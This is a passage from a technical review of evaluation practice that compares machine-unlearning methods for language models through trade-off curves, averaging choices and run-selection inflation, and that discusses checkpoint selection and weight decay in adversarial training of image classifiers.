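These gaps matter only where they could change the ranking. On the 10% split, gradient ascent has both lower retention and more left to forget than NPO, so better matching would only increase NPO's lead. On the 5% split, NPO kept seven points less than gradient ascent, which makes its forgetting look better than it would at equal retention. Interpolating between blends at two values of τ suggests that gradient ascent would still have about 0.6 left to forget at NPO's level of retention, so NPO would stay ahead.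 KL Min also beats NPO on that split, 0.095 to 0.110, using blends with identical retention, but the difference is very small.

Wang and colleagues state that the ranking on the 5% split stays the same whatever the value of τ. Their own figures for Llama-2-7B contradict this:

| τ | Gradient ascent: left on the forget set | NPO: left on the forget set | Gradient ascent: retention | NPO: retention |
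|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.122 | 0.189 | 42% | 65% |
| 0.6 | 0.158 | 0.281 | 57% | 78% |
| 0.9 | 0.701 | 0.116 | 92% | 87% |

Gradient ascent appears to win at the two lower values of τ, but NPO's blends kept about 20 points more of the retained score there, apparently because the search stopped too soon. If this NPO model is the one whose unblended scores appear above, it kept 60% before any blending, just enough to meet both lower requirements. The rule should then have chosen α = 1, giving a forget-set score of 0.089, and NPO would have won at every τ.

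Even with a perfect search, the score describes the blend, a model that nobody trained. This is a problem for a developer who plans to release the unlearned model itself, but not for one who plans to release the blend, which Wang and colleagues suggest as a practical repair.

Blending also doesn't show what a shorter run would have produced. Training follows a winding path through parameter space, while blended models lie on the straight line between the path's two ends. If a run reached a good checkpoint early and then continued for several epochs, the method is scored on points along that line, which may be far from the good checkpoint.

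Dorna and colleagues object that Wang and colleagues rely on extraction strength alone. The measure doesn't penalise over-unlearning or show whether the model still writes fluently when asked about the forgotten subjects. Blending also equalises only a narrow kind of "utility", the ability to complete answers about other invented authors, tested on 400 questions kept out of the unlearning data. Dorna and colleagues admit that their own benchmark, which combines ten measures, has the same limitations to a smaller degree.

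### Dominance and crossing curves

Varying α from 0 to 1 traces a whole trade-off curve, much as varying the training length or settings does. Researchers can compare whole curves without agreeing on a level of utility, at least when one method is better at every level.

One checkpoint dominates another if it is at least as good on both scores and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of checkpoints that no other checkpoint dominates. *Randomized Antipodal Search Done Right for Data Pareto Improvement of LLM Unlearning* (2026) applies this idea to the training data, where a better choice of forget and retain examples should improve forgetting or retention without harming the other. The paper also states that any unlearning method lies on a Pareto front. This is true of a method's best checkpoints when they are compared only with its other checkpoints, but another method's checkpoints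 may dominate all of them.

Checking for dominance may do little to rank two methods, as the invented runs of methods A and B show. On a graph with the share of target knowledge removed on the horizontal axis and utility on the vertical axis, both methods start at the top left, with nothing removed and full utility. A's checkpoints are at 60% removed with 98% utility, 85% with 90%, and 97% with 70%. B's are at 40% with 99%, 70% with 96%, and 88% with 92%. Only A's second checkpoint is dominated, because B's third is better on both scores. The other five are on the joint Pareto front, so neither method dominates the other.

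Joining the points with straight lines gives two curves that cross twice. B is slightly higher until about 45% of the knowledge has gone, A is higher from there to about 65%, and B is higher again until its last checkpoint at 88%. Beyond that, only A has any results. At 98% utility A removes about ten points more than B, and at 92% B removes about nine points more than A. A developer who can say how much utility the product needs can read the better method off the graph. (In a real experiment the first crossing would mean nothing, because the curves there are less than one point apart.)

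### The area a curve encloses

Researchers who want a single ranking from crossing curves can use the hypervolume, which with two scores is simply an area. They choose a fixed reference point with poor scores for both removal and utility. Each checkpoint that beats the reference point on both counts is the corner of a rectangle that stretches back to it, and the hypervolume is the total area the rectangles cover, with overlaps counted once. For checkpoints on a method's own Pareto front, sorted by rising removal S₁ < S₂ < … and therefore falling utility U₁ > U₂ > …, and a reference point (S₀, U₀), it is

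$$H=\sum_i (S_i-S_{i-1})(U_i-U_0)$$

With the reference point at zero removal and zero utility, A's area is 60 × 98 + 25 × 90 + 12 × 70 = 8,970 and B's is 8,496, so A ranks higher. The table shows the same calculation for other reference utilities.

| Reference utility | A's area | B's area | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8,970 | 8,496 | A |
| 50% | 4,120 | 4,096 | A |
| 60% | 3,150 | 3,216 | B |
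| 80% | 1,330 | 1,456 | B |

The order changes at a reference utility of about 53%. A's last checkpoint reaches 97% removal at 70% utility, which adds a lot of area when the reference is zero and none when it is 80%. The reference point therefore works as a softer utility floor, because a checkpoint just above it adds only a little area and one just below adds none. Somebody still has to decide at what utility a model becomes worthless. On a multiple-choice test, the accuracy of random guessing is a more natural reference point than zero.

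The area also depends on what the removal axis measures. If the goal is to match a retain model whose score corresponds to removing 85% of the knowledge, A's last checkpoint overshoots by 12 points. It is then further from the target than A's second checkpoint and has lower utility, so it adds nothing to the area.

The area also depends on how many checkpoints are saved, because adding one can enlarge it but never shrink it. A team that saves fifty checkpoints of its own method and three of a rival's gives its own method an advantage, even if the underlying curves are the same.

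### Averages as exchange rates

Most benchmarks report an average of one checkpoint's scores instead of a curve. Every average implies an exchange rate, the number of points of one score that make up for losing a point of another. In an arithmetic mean of removal S and utility U, the rate is always one to one. Chew and colleagues rank by the retain score minus the forget score, which has the same rate.

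In a harmonic mean the rate changes with the scores. Differentiating 2SU/(S + U) shows that losing one point of utility takes

$$\left(\frac{S}{U}\right)^2$$

points of removal to offset. At A's last checkpoint, with 97% removed and 70% utility, that is 1.9 points. At B's first, with 40% removed and 99% utility, it is 0.16. The harmonic mean gives most weight to whichever score is lower. On the invented runs this makes no difference to the result, because the best checkpoints have similar scores for removal and utility, and B wins under both averages by about 2.5 points.

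The choice of mean makes a large difference when one score is near zero. GradDiff came last in the three-score ranking by Dorna and colleagues, which uses a harmonic mean, because it scored only 0.003 for closeness to the retain model. Under an arithmetic mean of the same scores, it would get 0.59 and come second, behind SimNPO's 0.65, and RMU would fall from second to fourth. Doubling GradDiff's closeness score to 0.006 would double its harmonic mean, but a difference of 0.003 in a score built from membership tests could easily be noise.

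Dorna and colleagues say their ranking follows the SemEval contest's procedure, but the contest used an arithmetic mean for its final score. With a harmonic mean, AILS-NTUA would have scored 0.65 and SHA256 0.52, so the contest would not have needed a utility floor to rank AILS-NTUA's working model above SHA256's, which was nearly guessing. But ZJUKLAB, second among the teams that qualified, would have dropped to 0.12, below both YNU and Mr. Snuffleupagus, because its membership score was very low.

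The harmonic mean suits a purpose for which every score is essential, such as releasing a model that must be both private and useful. The arithmetic mean is more suitable when a high score on one measure can make up for a low score on another. Neither is a neutral default, and methods that tie under either can still differ in important ways. *Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) compared ten methods on models that handle images and text, and two of them tied for the highest overall score. GradDiff had forgotten more, while MIP-Editor, a method designed for such models, had kept more utility, so the better choice probably depends on whether privacy or usefulness matters more.

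### Papers that report curves

Some recent papers report more than one point per method. Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning*, plotted utility against unlearning quality for many training runs of each method, on three language models with up to 12 billion parameters. Their method, Partial Model Collapse, has the model answer each forget-set question several times, selects one answer, favouring those unlike the model's original answer, and trains the model on it. It never trains on the true answers.

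In Scholten and colleagues' plots, this method's Pareto front lies beyond those of six others, including gradient ascent, GradDiff and NPO. The older methods could not move far from the starting model without losing general ability. This is stronger evidence than a win at one operating point, because the method would win at any utility floor within the plotted range. The result still depends on the choice of axes, and Scholten and colleagues deliberately aim to remove information from the model's outputs rather than match a retain model.

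A curve over training time can show when a model loses utility. Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, trained a model to answer "No idea" to forget-set questions and tracked its utility throughout the run, measured as how often its answers to general prompts beat the starting model's (the win rate). With a loss based on the KL divergence, the win rate dropped sharply early on and never recovered. It stayed almost level with a loss based on the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a related but bounded measure.

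Singh and colleagues explain the difference by the size of the first steps. If q is the probability the model gives to the desired token, the two losses push on the model's raw output scores with total strengths of

$$2(1-q)\qquad\text{and}\qquad q(1-q)\ln\frac{1+q}{q}$$

At the start, the model hardly ever answers "No idea", so q is tiny. When q is 0.001, the KL loss pushes with a strength of 2.0 and the Jensen-Shannon loss with 0.007. The retain loss doesn't counteract either yet, because the model hasn't changed. The KL version lost utility almost immediately, so stopping somewhat earlier would not have prevented the drop. A score from the final checkpoint would show the drop but not how early it happened.

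Singh and colleagues also show how much a curve depends on the test used to produce it. They asked each forget-set question in many wordings, sometimes after a few unrelated questions and answers, and counted a fact as forgotten only if the model failed every time. Every method scored worse on this test than on a single question, but by different amounts, so curves drawn from the two tests could differ in shape as well as height.

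Curves like those of Scholten and colleagues take a great deal of computing. The team tried 100 settings with five random seeds each, or 500 runs per method. Running the full search for seven methods would take 3,500 runs on each language model. Dorna and colleagues report that a TOFU experiment on a 1-billion-parameter model takes about 15 minutes. At that speed, 3,500 runs would occupy one processor for about 36 days, and larger models would take much longer. Saving ten checkpoints from a single run takes far less computing, but the resulting curve describes the method at only one learning rate and one value of λ.

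Evaluation can cost more than training. In *Learning What to Forget* (2026), a commercial language model judged the answers in the full evaluation, and each evaluation cost about $180 in fees. Evaluating 500 runs that way would cost $90,000 per method, so the researchers tuned every method on a cheaper substitute score and used the full evaluation only for the results they reported.

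## Choosing which run to report

A team that trains dozens of runs per method usually reports the score of only one. Choosing that run is a stopping rule across experiments, because the team tries settings, random seeds, checkpoints or contest submissions until it has a result it is willing to report. Even if all the runs were equally good, the best score would overstate what the method normally achieves.

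### How much the best run flatters a method

Suppose a method's n runs are equally good and their scores differ only by independent normal noise, with mean μ and standard deviation s. The best score is below a given value only if all n scores are. With Φ for the standard normal distribution function, the chance that the best lies no more than x standard deviations above the mean is therefore Φ(x)ⁿ. Differentiating gives the density of the best score, and averaging over it gives

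$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best}]=\mu+c_n s,\qquad c_n=n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx$$

where φ is the standard normal density.

| Number of runs n | Expected inflation of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56s |
| 5 | 1.16s |
| 20 | 1.87s |
| 27 | 2.00s |
| 50 | 2.25s |
| 100 | 2.51s |

The first few runs add the most. Going from one run to five adds 1.16s, while going from 50 to 100 adds about 0.25s.

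A method therefore looks better when its developers try it more often. If two methods are equally good and one gets n runs and the other m, each of the n + m runs is equally likely to be the best, so the first method has the best run with probability n/(n + m). This holds for any continuous noise. With 27 runs against one, the method with more runs has the best run 96% of the time. A team that keeps training until it beats a rival's single published score has a 90% chance of succeeding within nine runs, even if its method is only as good as the rival's.

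Real runs are seldom independent. If the correlation between any two scores is ρ, the inflation shrinks to c_n s√(1 − ρ), because luck shared by all the runs doesn't affect which one scores highest. Neighbouring checkpoints from one run tend to be very similar, so picking the best of ten checkpoints usually inflates the score less than picking the best of ten separate runs.

Testing the best run again on new questions removes part of the inflation in its score, and retraining with new seeds removes the rest. Part of the noise comes from training, since a lucky seed can produce a model that really is better, and part comes from the test, whose questions may happen to suit the model. If the training and test noise have standard deviations of 0.04 and 0.03, the total s is 0.05, and the best of 27 runs will score about 0.10 above the average. Testing the same checkpoint on new questions removes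 about 0.036 of this inflation, because the test accounts for 9/25 of the variance. Retraining with the same settings and new seeds also removes the remaining 0.064.

A developer who plans to release the chosen checkpoint can check its score on new questions alone, because the released model keeps any benefit of a lucky seed. A researcher who recommends the method to others needs to check it with new training runs. If some settings really are better, the advantage that tuning is meant to find will still appear on new questions and in new runs.

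### Five submissions or 27 trials

The SemEval organisers set aside a fifth of the public documents for validation but scored teams on hidden documents, so lucky results on the public ones could not inflate the ranking. But Ramakrishna and colleagues allowed each team up to five submissions, to encourage varied approaches, and used the one that scored best on the hidden data. They received more than 100 submissions from 24 teams, an average of more than four per team.

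If scores varied as much as in Bronec and Helcl's repeated runs, the best of five equally good submissions would score 0.02 to 0.10 too high. AILS-NTUA's lead of 0.219 over the next eligible team on the 7B model is well above this range, but ZJUKLAB's lead of 0.017 over YNU is below it. Extra submissions also make a utility floor easier to pass. Code that passes the floor half the time has a 97% chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

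Dorna and colleagues gave each of their eight unlearning methods 27 trials, because tuning can greatly improve even simple baselines. However, the grids they list contain 20, 24 or 27 combinations of settings. The difference hardly matters, because when runs differ only by chance, the best of 27 beats the best of 20 by only 0.13 standard deviations on average.

They selected each method's settings by the harmonic mean of its forgetting and utility scores. They did not tune on closeness to the retain model, although it counted towards the final ranking, because in practice a developer has neither a retain model nor well-matched unseen data. This made the tuning realistic but favoured over-unlearning, since the retain model would have had a lower tuning score than GradDiff.

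GradDiff's last place in the final ranking therefore reflects the settings that did best on forgetting and utility, and a gentler setting might have come closer to the retain model. Dorna and colleagues acknowledge that how settings are selected can change the ranking considerably, and they leave open which measures are suitable for selection.

### Selecting on one score and reporting another

*Learning What to Forget* searched more widely. Its own method, ATWU, learns during training which tokens carry the information to be forgotten. On TOFU, the paper gave each method 50 trials on a 1-billion-parameter model, starting from the settings recommended by the method's developers, and then five trials of the learning rate on an 8-billion-parameter model. On RWKU, a benchmark for forgetting real public figures, it used 20 trials and then five.

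On TOFU, they selected runs by extraction strength on the retain set minus extraction strength on the forget set, a measure that takes little compute. For the score they reported, a language model judged answers to reworded questions, and they subtracted the percentage drop in the retain-set score from the percentage drop in the forget-set score. On the forget set, they counted only the most revealing answer to each question.

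Selecting a run with one score and reporting another reduces inflation. If the noise in the two scores has correlation r, the reported score is too high by only r c_n s. However, the selection score, which is easier to compute, may favour the wrong run. The results below are for the 8-billion-parameter model with 400 questions to forget. WGA and SatImp are earlier methods that weight tokens differently, and JensUn is the Jensen-Shannon method of Singh and colleagues.

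| Method | Selection score | Reported score | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 0.956 | 85.9 | 50.5% |
| ATWU | 0.940 | 91.7 | 58.0% |
| WGA | 0.924 | 62.1 | 60.0% |
| SatImp | 0.917 | 75.6 | 53.5% |
| JensUn | 0.910 | 88.3 | 11.0% |
| SimNPO | 0.828 | 62.8 | 50.5% |
| NPO | 0.798 | 43.0 | 48.5% |
| GradDiff | 0.742 | 22.4 | 48.0% |
| DPO | 0.547 | 44.5 | 38.5% |

The two scores rank the methods fairly similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.75, but RMU leads on the selection score and ATWU on the reported one. A more serious problem is that the selection score doesn't measure general writing, so the search could select a model that had lost much of that ability. The JensUn model won only 11% of comparisons with the starting model on general prompts, although Singh and colleagues had found that a Jensen-Shannon loss kept the win rate almost level.

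These figures compare different methods, but the selection score was meant to find the best settings within each method. The researchers judged only the selected models, so they have little evidence of how well the score worked for this purpose.

### Baselines that nobody tuned

RMU shows how much tuning can change a method's ranking. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, it left more of the forget set intact than any other method on two of the three splits. In *Learning What to Forget*, it beat every preference-based method by a wide margin. The paper calls RMU the runner-up, which is correct only if JensUn is excluded for the poor text it produces. The paper's search chose a different layer and scrambling strength from those researchers usually report for RMU. The evaluations also differ, so tuning may not explain the whole change.

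Many comparisons run the baselines with default settings. In *Causal Routing for Unlearning*, Prenkaj, D'Angelo and colleagues (2026) propose CRU, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged and trains small added modules to damp chosen neurons when a prompt concerns the forgotten material. They used default settings for the baselines on both TOFU and RWKU. For CRU, they used a recommended learning rate on TOFU and a small grid search on RWKU. Defaults need no extra computing, and researchers who use them can't be accused of picking settings to make a rival look bad. But a default that suits one model or forget set can be far too aggressive for another.

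NPO and SimNPO reduced an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's utility to zero when it was trained to forget 400 TOFU questions, while CRU kept it at 0.53. In the tuned comparison by Dorna and colleagues, NPO kept 99% of a smaller Llama model's utility and SimNPO kept all of it, on a score that includes the same TOFU utility measure. The settings therefore probably caused at least part of the collapse. But the tuned models forgot less, so these results don't show that NPO could match CRU's utility at equal forgetting.

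Prenkaj and colleagues report that CRU's advantage over every baseline is statistically significant across four models and two forget sets. A significance test helps rule out chance as the explanation, but it can't correct for unsuitable settings that weaken a baseline in all eight comparisons.

They also publish CRU's results for four values of the threshold that determines how many neurons it may damp. On Llama, with 40 questions to forget, the forgetting score ranged from 0.25 to 0.67, with no steady trend. Readers can see from this range how much the choice of threshold matters for CRU, but they have no such range for the baselines.

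Other researchers copy baseline scores from earlier papers. In *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) propose ERUF, which suppresses a pattern of internal activity linked to a particular person and then trains the suppression into the model. On TOFU, they compared one run of ERUF with scores from the 2024 paper that introduced SimNPO. ERUF had a forget quality of 0.99, against 0.45 for SimNPO and 0.29 for NPO. They say that using the standard TOFU model and a single run makes their result directly comparable with published ones.

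Copying earlier scores saves computing and uses results that the original researchers endorsed. It also carries over their tuning, which may have favoured their own method. The new method, ERUF, may not have had much tuning either. Mahmood and colleagues ran it on TOFU with its main settings from their experiments on famous musicians, and they describe no search for better settings on TOFU.

In the experiments on musicians, the researchers ran each rival method once, using public code and the published settings, and ran ERUF with three seeds where they could. They also tried three settings of the gate that controls when ERUF suppresses activity, with two seeds each. With the default setting, the probability of words associated with the forgotten musicians fell to 6% of its level in the starting model. With either of the other two settings, it rose above the starting level on average. ERUF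 would have failed this test with a poorly chosen gate setting, so a single run of a rival method with settings from another experiment is weak evidence against that method.

### Is it legitimate to tune on the forget set?

In ordinary machine learning, tuning on the test data is a mistake because that data represents examples the model will be given later. Dorna and colleagues argue that unlearning is different because the developer wants to remove a specific forget set, so checking the model against that set and adjusting the settings before release is part of doing the job thoroughly.

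The argument justifies tuning on the forget set's content, but a benchmark tests that content with particular questions, and users will ask others. Dorna and colleagues cite work in which rewording the questions raised the scores of supposedly unlearned models tenfold. Two of the four forgetting measures in their tuning objective use paraphrased answers, which partly addresses the problem, but a model tuned this way could still reveal the information when someone rephrases the question or asks about a related fact.

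*Learning What to Forget* compares two methods with nearly equal selection scores but very different reported scores. FUNDIAL, which concentrates forgetting on nouns, reduced a small model's extraction strength on the forget set from 0.706 to 0.047. Its selection score was 0.712, compared with 0.717 for ATWU. But when the judge scored answers to reworded questions, FUNDIAL's forget-set score had fallen only from 93 to about 55, while ATWU's was 14.5. The reported scores were 35.4 for FUNDIAL and 78.1 for ATWU.

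Settings tuned on one forget set may also fail on another. The researchers tuned every method to forget 400 questions, then reused the settings to forget 40. They kept the number of epochs the same, so the smaller set meant about a tenth of the training steps. JensUn's reported score on the larger model dropped from 88.3 to 0 because it now forgot very little and still damaged retained answers. DPO's score rose from 44.5 to 70.6, the highest of any method on the smaller set.

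Whether tuning on the forget set is fair therefore depends on the claim. It is fair if the developer can run a new search for every deletion request and checks the result with questions not used in the search. To show that a method works with fixed settings, researchers need to test it on a forget set they didn't use for tuning, as in the SemEval contest.

### Remedies and what they cost

Giving every method the same number of trials removes most of the advantage a method gains from extra trials. At roughly 15 minutes per experiment on a small model, 27 trials for each of eight methods take 54 hours on one processor. Running each method once, without tuning, takes two hours.

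Giving each method the same number of trials does not always search them equally well, though. RMU has several settings that affect one another, while GradDiff has few. For RMU on the larger model, *Learning What to Forget* searched learning rates up to five times the rate tuned on the smaller one. It selected a rate about 4.5 times as high, so a better rate may lie outside the range. A trial budget also doesn't count the versions that researchers try while designing their own method. On the small model, three versions of ATWU's loss scored 27.2, 58.5 and 78.1. Differences that large are unlikely to be luck, but choosing the best of many similar versions would inflate its score, just as choosing among runs does.

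Using a cheaper score for selection than for reporting can save money. At about $180 per evaluation, judging all 55 TOFU trials would have cost $9,900 per method. But the cheaper score may select a model like JensUn's. Adding a quick check of general writing to the selection score would probably have prevented that, though every trial would have taken longer to evaluate.

Running several seeds is practical if researchers do it only for the selected settings. After a search of 27 runs, five new runs bring the total to 32, whereas five seeds for every setting would take 135. The average should leave out the run that scored best in the search. If that run is one of the five, a fifth of its inflation remains in the average, about 0.4s, which is nearly as large as the standard error. Changing only the unlearning seed also does not measure the variation between starting models. *Learning What to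 Forget* reports final results from single runs because of the cost of computing and judging. Five judged runs would have cost $900 per method instead of $180.

Writing down the selection rule before the first run takes almost no computing, but it limits the researchers' freedom to correct a bad choice. *Learning What to Forget* selected trials automatically, with one exception. The researchers judged that SatImp's top trial on RWKU had forgotten too little, so they used the second-best trial and disclosed the change. The rejected model still reproduced 13% of the target material on their measure, but the NPO, SimNPO and DPO models in the final comparison reproduced 22% to 50%. For NPO and SimNPO, none of the top three trials had forgotten more than the selected one, so limiting the exception to SatImp may have made little difference. A maximum for reproduced material, set in advance, would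 have applied to every method, but the researchers would also have had to decide what to do with a method that never met it.

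## Adversarial training: best checkpoint or last checkpoint

In adversarial training, a classifier's robustness can peak midway through a run and then steadily decline. Two papers can therefore report very different scores for the same method if one uses the last checkpoint and the other uses the best. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers trained from scratch, but the choice of checkpoint works the same way in fine-tuning.

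### The attack inside the training loop

For images, the attacker adds a small change δ to the pixel values, so the two nested optimisations of adversarial training become

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big)$$

where f_θ is the classifier, x_i an image and y_i its correct label. The condition under the inner maximum means that no pixel value may change by more than ε. A common limit is 8/255, or eight levels on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255.

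Finding the exact maximum is impractical for a large network, so trainers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD):

1. Start from a random change within the limit.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which shows whether raising or lowering each value would increase the loss.
3. Move every value by a fixed step α in that direction.
4. Cut back any change that exceeds ε.
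5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, typically 10 or 20 times.

One round of steps 2 to 4 is

$$\delta \leftarrow \text{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\epsilon]}\Big(\delta+\alpha\,\text{sign}\,\nabla_x\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big)$$

With a limit of eight levels and a step of two, a value that starts three levels above the original and keeps rising goes to five levels above, then seven, then stops at eight. The trainer updates the parameters to lower the loss on the altered images, then attacks the next batch.

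Robust error is the share of test images that the model misclassifies when they are attacked in the same way. A stronger attack causes more mistakes, so robust errors are comparable only if they are measured with the same attack. PGD-10 and PGD-20 are attacks of 10 and 20 steps.

### Robust overfitting

In ordinary deep learning, longer training seldom hurts performance on test data. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, showed that it often does in adversarial training. They trained a classifier with PGD on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and lowered the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150. Shortly after the first drop, robust error on the test images reached a low of 43.2%. By the end of the run it had risen to 51.4%, although robust error on the training images had kept falling. They named this pattern robust overfitting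 and found it on other datasets too:

| Dataset | Robust error, best checkpoint | Robust error, end of training |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The end-of-training figures are averages over the last five epochs. On CIFAR-10, results varied by only about 0.4 points across those epochs, so chance can't explain a rise of 8.2 points. The ImageNet figure is less precise, with a standard deviation of 8.9 points, and it comes from further training of models released by another team.

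The drop in learning rate seems to trigger the overfitting. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, kept the rate constant in one run and saw no overfitting. When they lowered it at different epochs in other runs, overfitting began right after each drop. Rice and colleagues tried more gradual schedules, but robust error still rose late in training, and its lowest point was higher than with a sudden drop.

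Wang and colleagues argue that a smaller learning rate lets the classifier memorise the particular alterations in its training images, and so learn false associations that an attacker can exploit on new images. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) instead attributes the problem to memorisation of labels that treat one class as certain and all others as impossible.

The amount of overfitting also depends on the perturbation limit, ε. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) compared limits from 2/255 to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and found mild overfitting at the smallest limit and more at larger ones. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, overfitting peaked at about 10/255 and declined at larger limits. The choice between best and last checkpoint therefore matters much less in a paper that tests only very small perturbations.

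### TRADES against plain PGD training

Before 2020, many papers presented new training methods as improvements on plain PGD training. The best known was TRADES, which also penalises differences between the classifier's outputs on an image and on its altered copy. The TRADES paper reported a robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, which other researchers regarded as a substantial advance.

Rice and colleagues ran the public TRADES code for a full training schedule. The best checkpoint had a robust error of 44.1%, and the final checkpoint had 50.6%. They then took the best checkpoint from plain PGD training, on what they describe as the same architecture, and tested it with the 20-step attack from the TRADES paper. Its robust error was 42.3%, slightly better than the published TRADES result.

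The paper's own version of the attack was a little stronger, giving a robust error of 43.2% for the PGD model and 45.0% for the published TRADES model. The fair comparisons are therefore 42.3% with 43.4% under the weaker attack, or 43.2% with 45.0% under the stronger one. The paper's introduction compares 43.2% with 43.4%, which mixes the two attacks and makes the difference look smaller than it was.

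Rice and colleagues conclude that early stopping can match the gains of almost all recent methods. Much of the apparent progress came from comparing a new method's best checkpoint with the last checkpoint of plain PGD training.

The choice of checkpoint also affects how much remedies for overfitting appear to help. On a smaller network, Rice and colleagues tried cutout, which masks a random patch of each training image. The run ended at 48.8% robust error, but its best checkpoint reached 46.7%, the same as the best checkpoint without cutout. Mixup, which blends pairs of images, ended at 49.1% and reached 46.3% at its best. A researcher who looked only at last checkpoints could conclude that either technique raises the robustness training can achieve, when it mostly reduces the damage from training too long.

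Extra unlabelled images were the exception, lowering the best robust error to 40.2%, but the error fluctuated so much between epochs that it averaged 47.1% at the end of training.

### Early stopping without the test set

The best checkpoints above are those with the lowest error on the test images. Choosing them this way can inflate the score through luck, but early stopping doesn't need test data. A trainer can set aside some training images, attack them after every epoch and keep the checkpoint that does best on them.

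Rice and colleagues chose a checkpoint using 1,000 of the CIFAR-10 training images. Its robust error on the test set was 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the checkpoint they would have chosen using the test set itself. The difference is about 20 of the 10,000 test images.

The leak was small here because the dip in robust error was deep and the test set was large. With 10,000 images, sampling alone gives a standard error of about 0.5 points, and neighbouring checkpoints tend to fail on many of the same images, so chance differences between them are small. With 1,000 validation images, the standard error is about 1.6 points, which is precise enough to find a dip several points deep but not to choose reliably between two epochs that differ by half a point. Attacking these 1,000 images takes about 2% of the computation needed to attack the other 49,000.

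Early stopping can sometimes work without a validation set. *Fast is better than free* (2020) studies a form of adversarial training that takes less compute because it attacks each image in a single step. Some versions suddenly fail within a couple of epochs because the classifier learns to resist the one-step attack but not stronger ones. This "catastrophic overfitting" differs from robust overfitting. The paper's remedy is to run a PGD attack periodically on a batch of training images and stop when the classifier begins to fail.

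### Weight decay

The methods in these comparisons differed in more than early stopping. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) tabulates the settings behind 21 published methods. Training lasted from 30 to 300 epochs, and only two methods, TRADES and the PGD training of Rice and colleagues, stopped early. The papers also used three different values of weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every step.

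Weight decay mattered about as much as the choice of checkpoint. Pang and colleagues trained a large classifier with PGD and reported the checkpoint that did best against PGD-10. Its robust accuracy was 49.45% with a weight decay of 0.0001 and 56.60% with 0.0005. Accuracy on unaltered images hardly changed (85.87% and 86.07%), so a researcher who tuned only on that measure would have missed the effect.

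TRADES used a weight decay of 0.0002, and Rice and colleagues used 0.0005. Pang and colleagues ran both methods at both values on the same architecture. Their results are below, with accuracies converted to robust error, so lower is better. AutoAttack is a stronger test that combines four attacks.

| Method | Weight decay | Robust error, PGD-10 | Robust error, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD | 0.0002 | 47.9% | 51.3% |
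| TRADES | 0.0002 | 45.4% | 49.1% |
| Plain PGD | 0.0005 | 43.4% | 47.8% |
| TRADES | 0.0005 | 42.6% | 46.2% |

At equal weight decay, TRADES beats plain PGD training by 0.8 to 2.5 points. But plain PGD training with a weight decay of 0.0005 beats TRADES with 0.0002 by 2.0 points under PGD-10, a lead similar to the one Rice and colleagues found. Their result therefore shows that the advantage of TRADES was smaller than the effect of settings that few people were comparing, not that TRADES had no advantage. The differences between TRADES and plain PGD are small enough that repeated runs would help confirm them.

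A low weight decay also makes robust overfitting start sooner, so the choice of weight decay interacts with the choice of checkpoint. Pang and colleagues tried lowering the learning rate before overfitting began, and a weight decay of 0.0005 still gave the most robust classifier.

Other work found similar sensitivity to weight decay. In *Learning Diverse-Structured Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2021), raising it from 0.0003 to 0.0005 cut robust error from 51.7% to 45.9%, but raising it to 0.0007 brought the error back up to 50.3%. Papers also continued to use different settings. *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions* (2024) found that two competing methods for unbalanced datasets had used 0.0005 and 0.0002, and that the higher value gave clearly better results.

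### Reporting both checkpoints

Some later papers report both the best and the last checkpoint. Wang and colleagues did so for about ten methods on two architectures, choosing the best checkpoint with PGD-20 on a validation set. The table gives robust error on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack for five of the methods.

| Method | Smaller network: best | Smaller network: last | Larger network: best | Larger network: last |
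|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD | 52.5% | 57.7% | 48.1% | 54.1% |
| TRADES | 51.9% | 53.6% | 47.2% | 54.4% |
| Weight averaging | 50.1% | 56.2% | 47.4% | 53.7% |
| AWP | 49.9% | 50.2% | 46.7% | 46.6% |
| ReBAT | 48.9% | 48.8% | 45.2% | 45.2% |

On the smaller network, TRADES leads plain PGD by 0.6 points when both use their best checkpoint and by 4.1 points when both use their last. Comparing the best TRADES checkpoint with the last PGD checkpoint would give a lead of 5.8 points. On the larger network, TRADES is ahead at the best checkpoint and very slightly behind at the last.

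Weight averaging evaluates a running average of the parameters from throughout training. Its ranking relative to TRADES reverses by a wider margin. On the smaller network, it is 1.8 points better than TRADES at the best checkpoint and 2.6 points worse at the last.

AWP and ReBAT nearly close the gap between best and last. AWP trains the classifier to withstand small changes to its parameters as well as to its inputs. ReBAT, the method of Wang and colleagues, lowers the learning rate less sharply and uses a running average of the classifier's own parameters as a reference model. With φ for the averaged parameters and x̃ for an altered image, it minimises

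$$L=\ell\big(f_\theta(\tilde x),y\big)+\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_\theta(\tilde x)\,\|\,f_\varphi(\tilde x)\big)$$

The penalty discourages the classifier from moving quickly away from its recent states. *Enhancing Adversarial Training via Reweighting Optimization Trajectory* (2023), whose method also combines parameters from earlier in the run, likewise reports both the best and last checkpoints and finds no loss of robustness from the best to the last.

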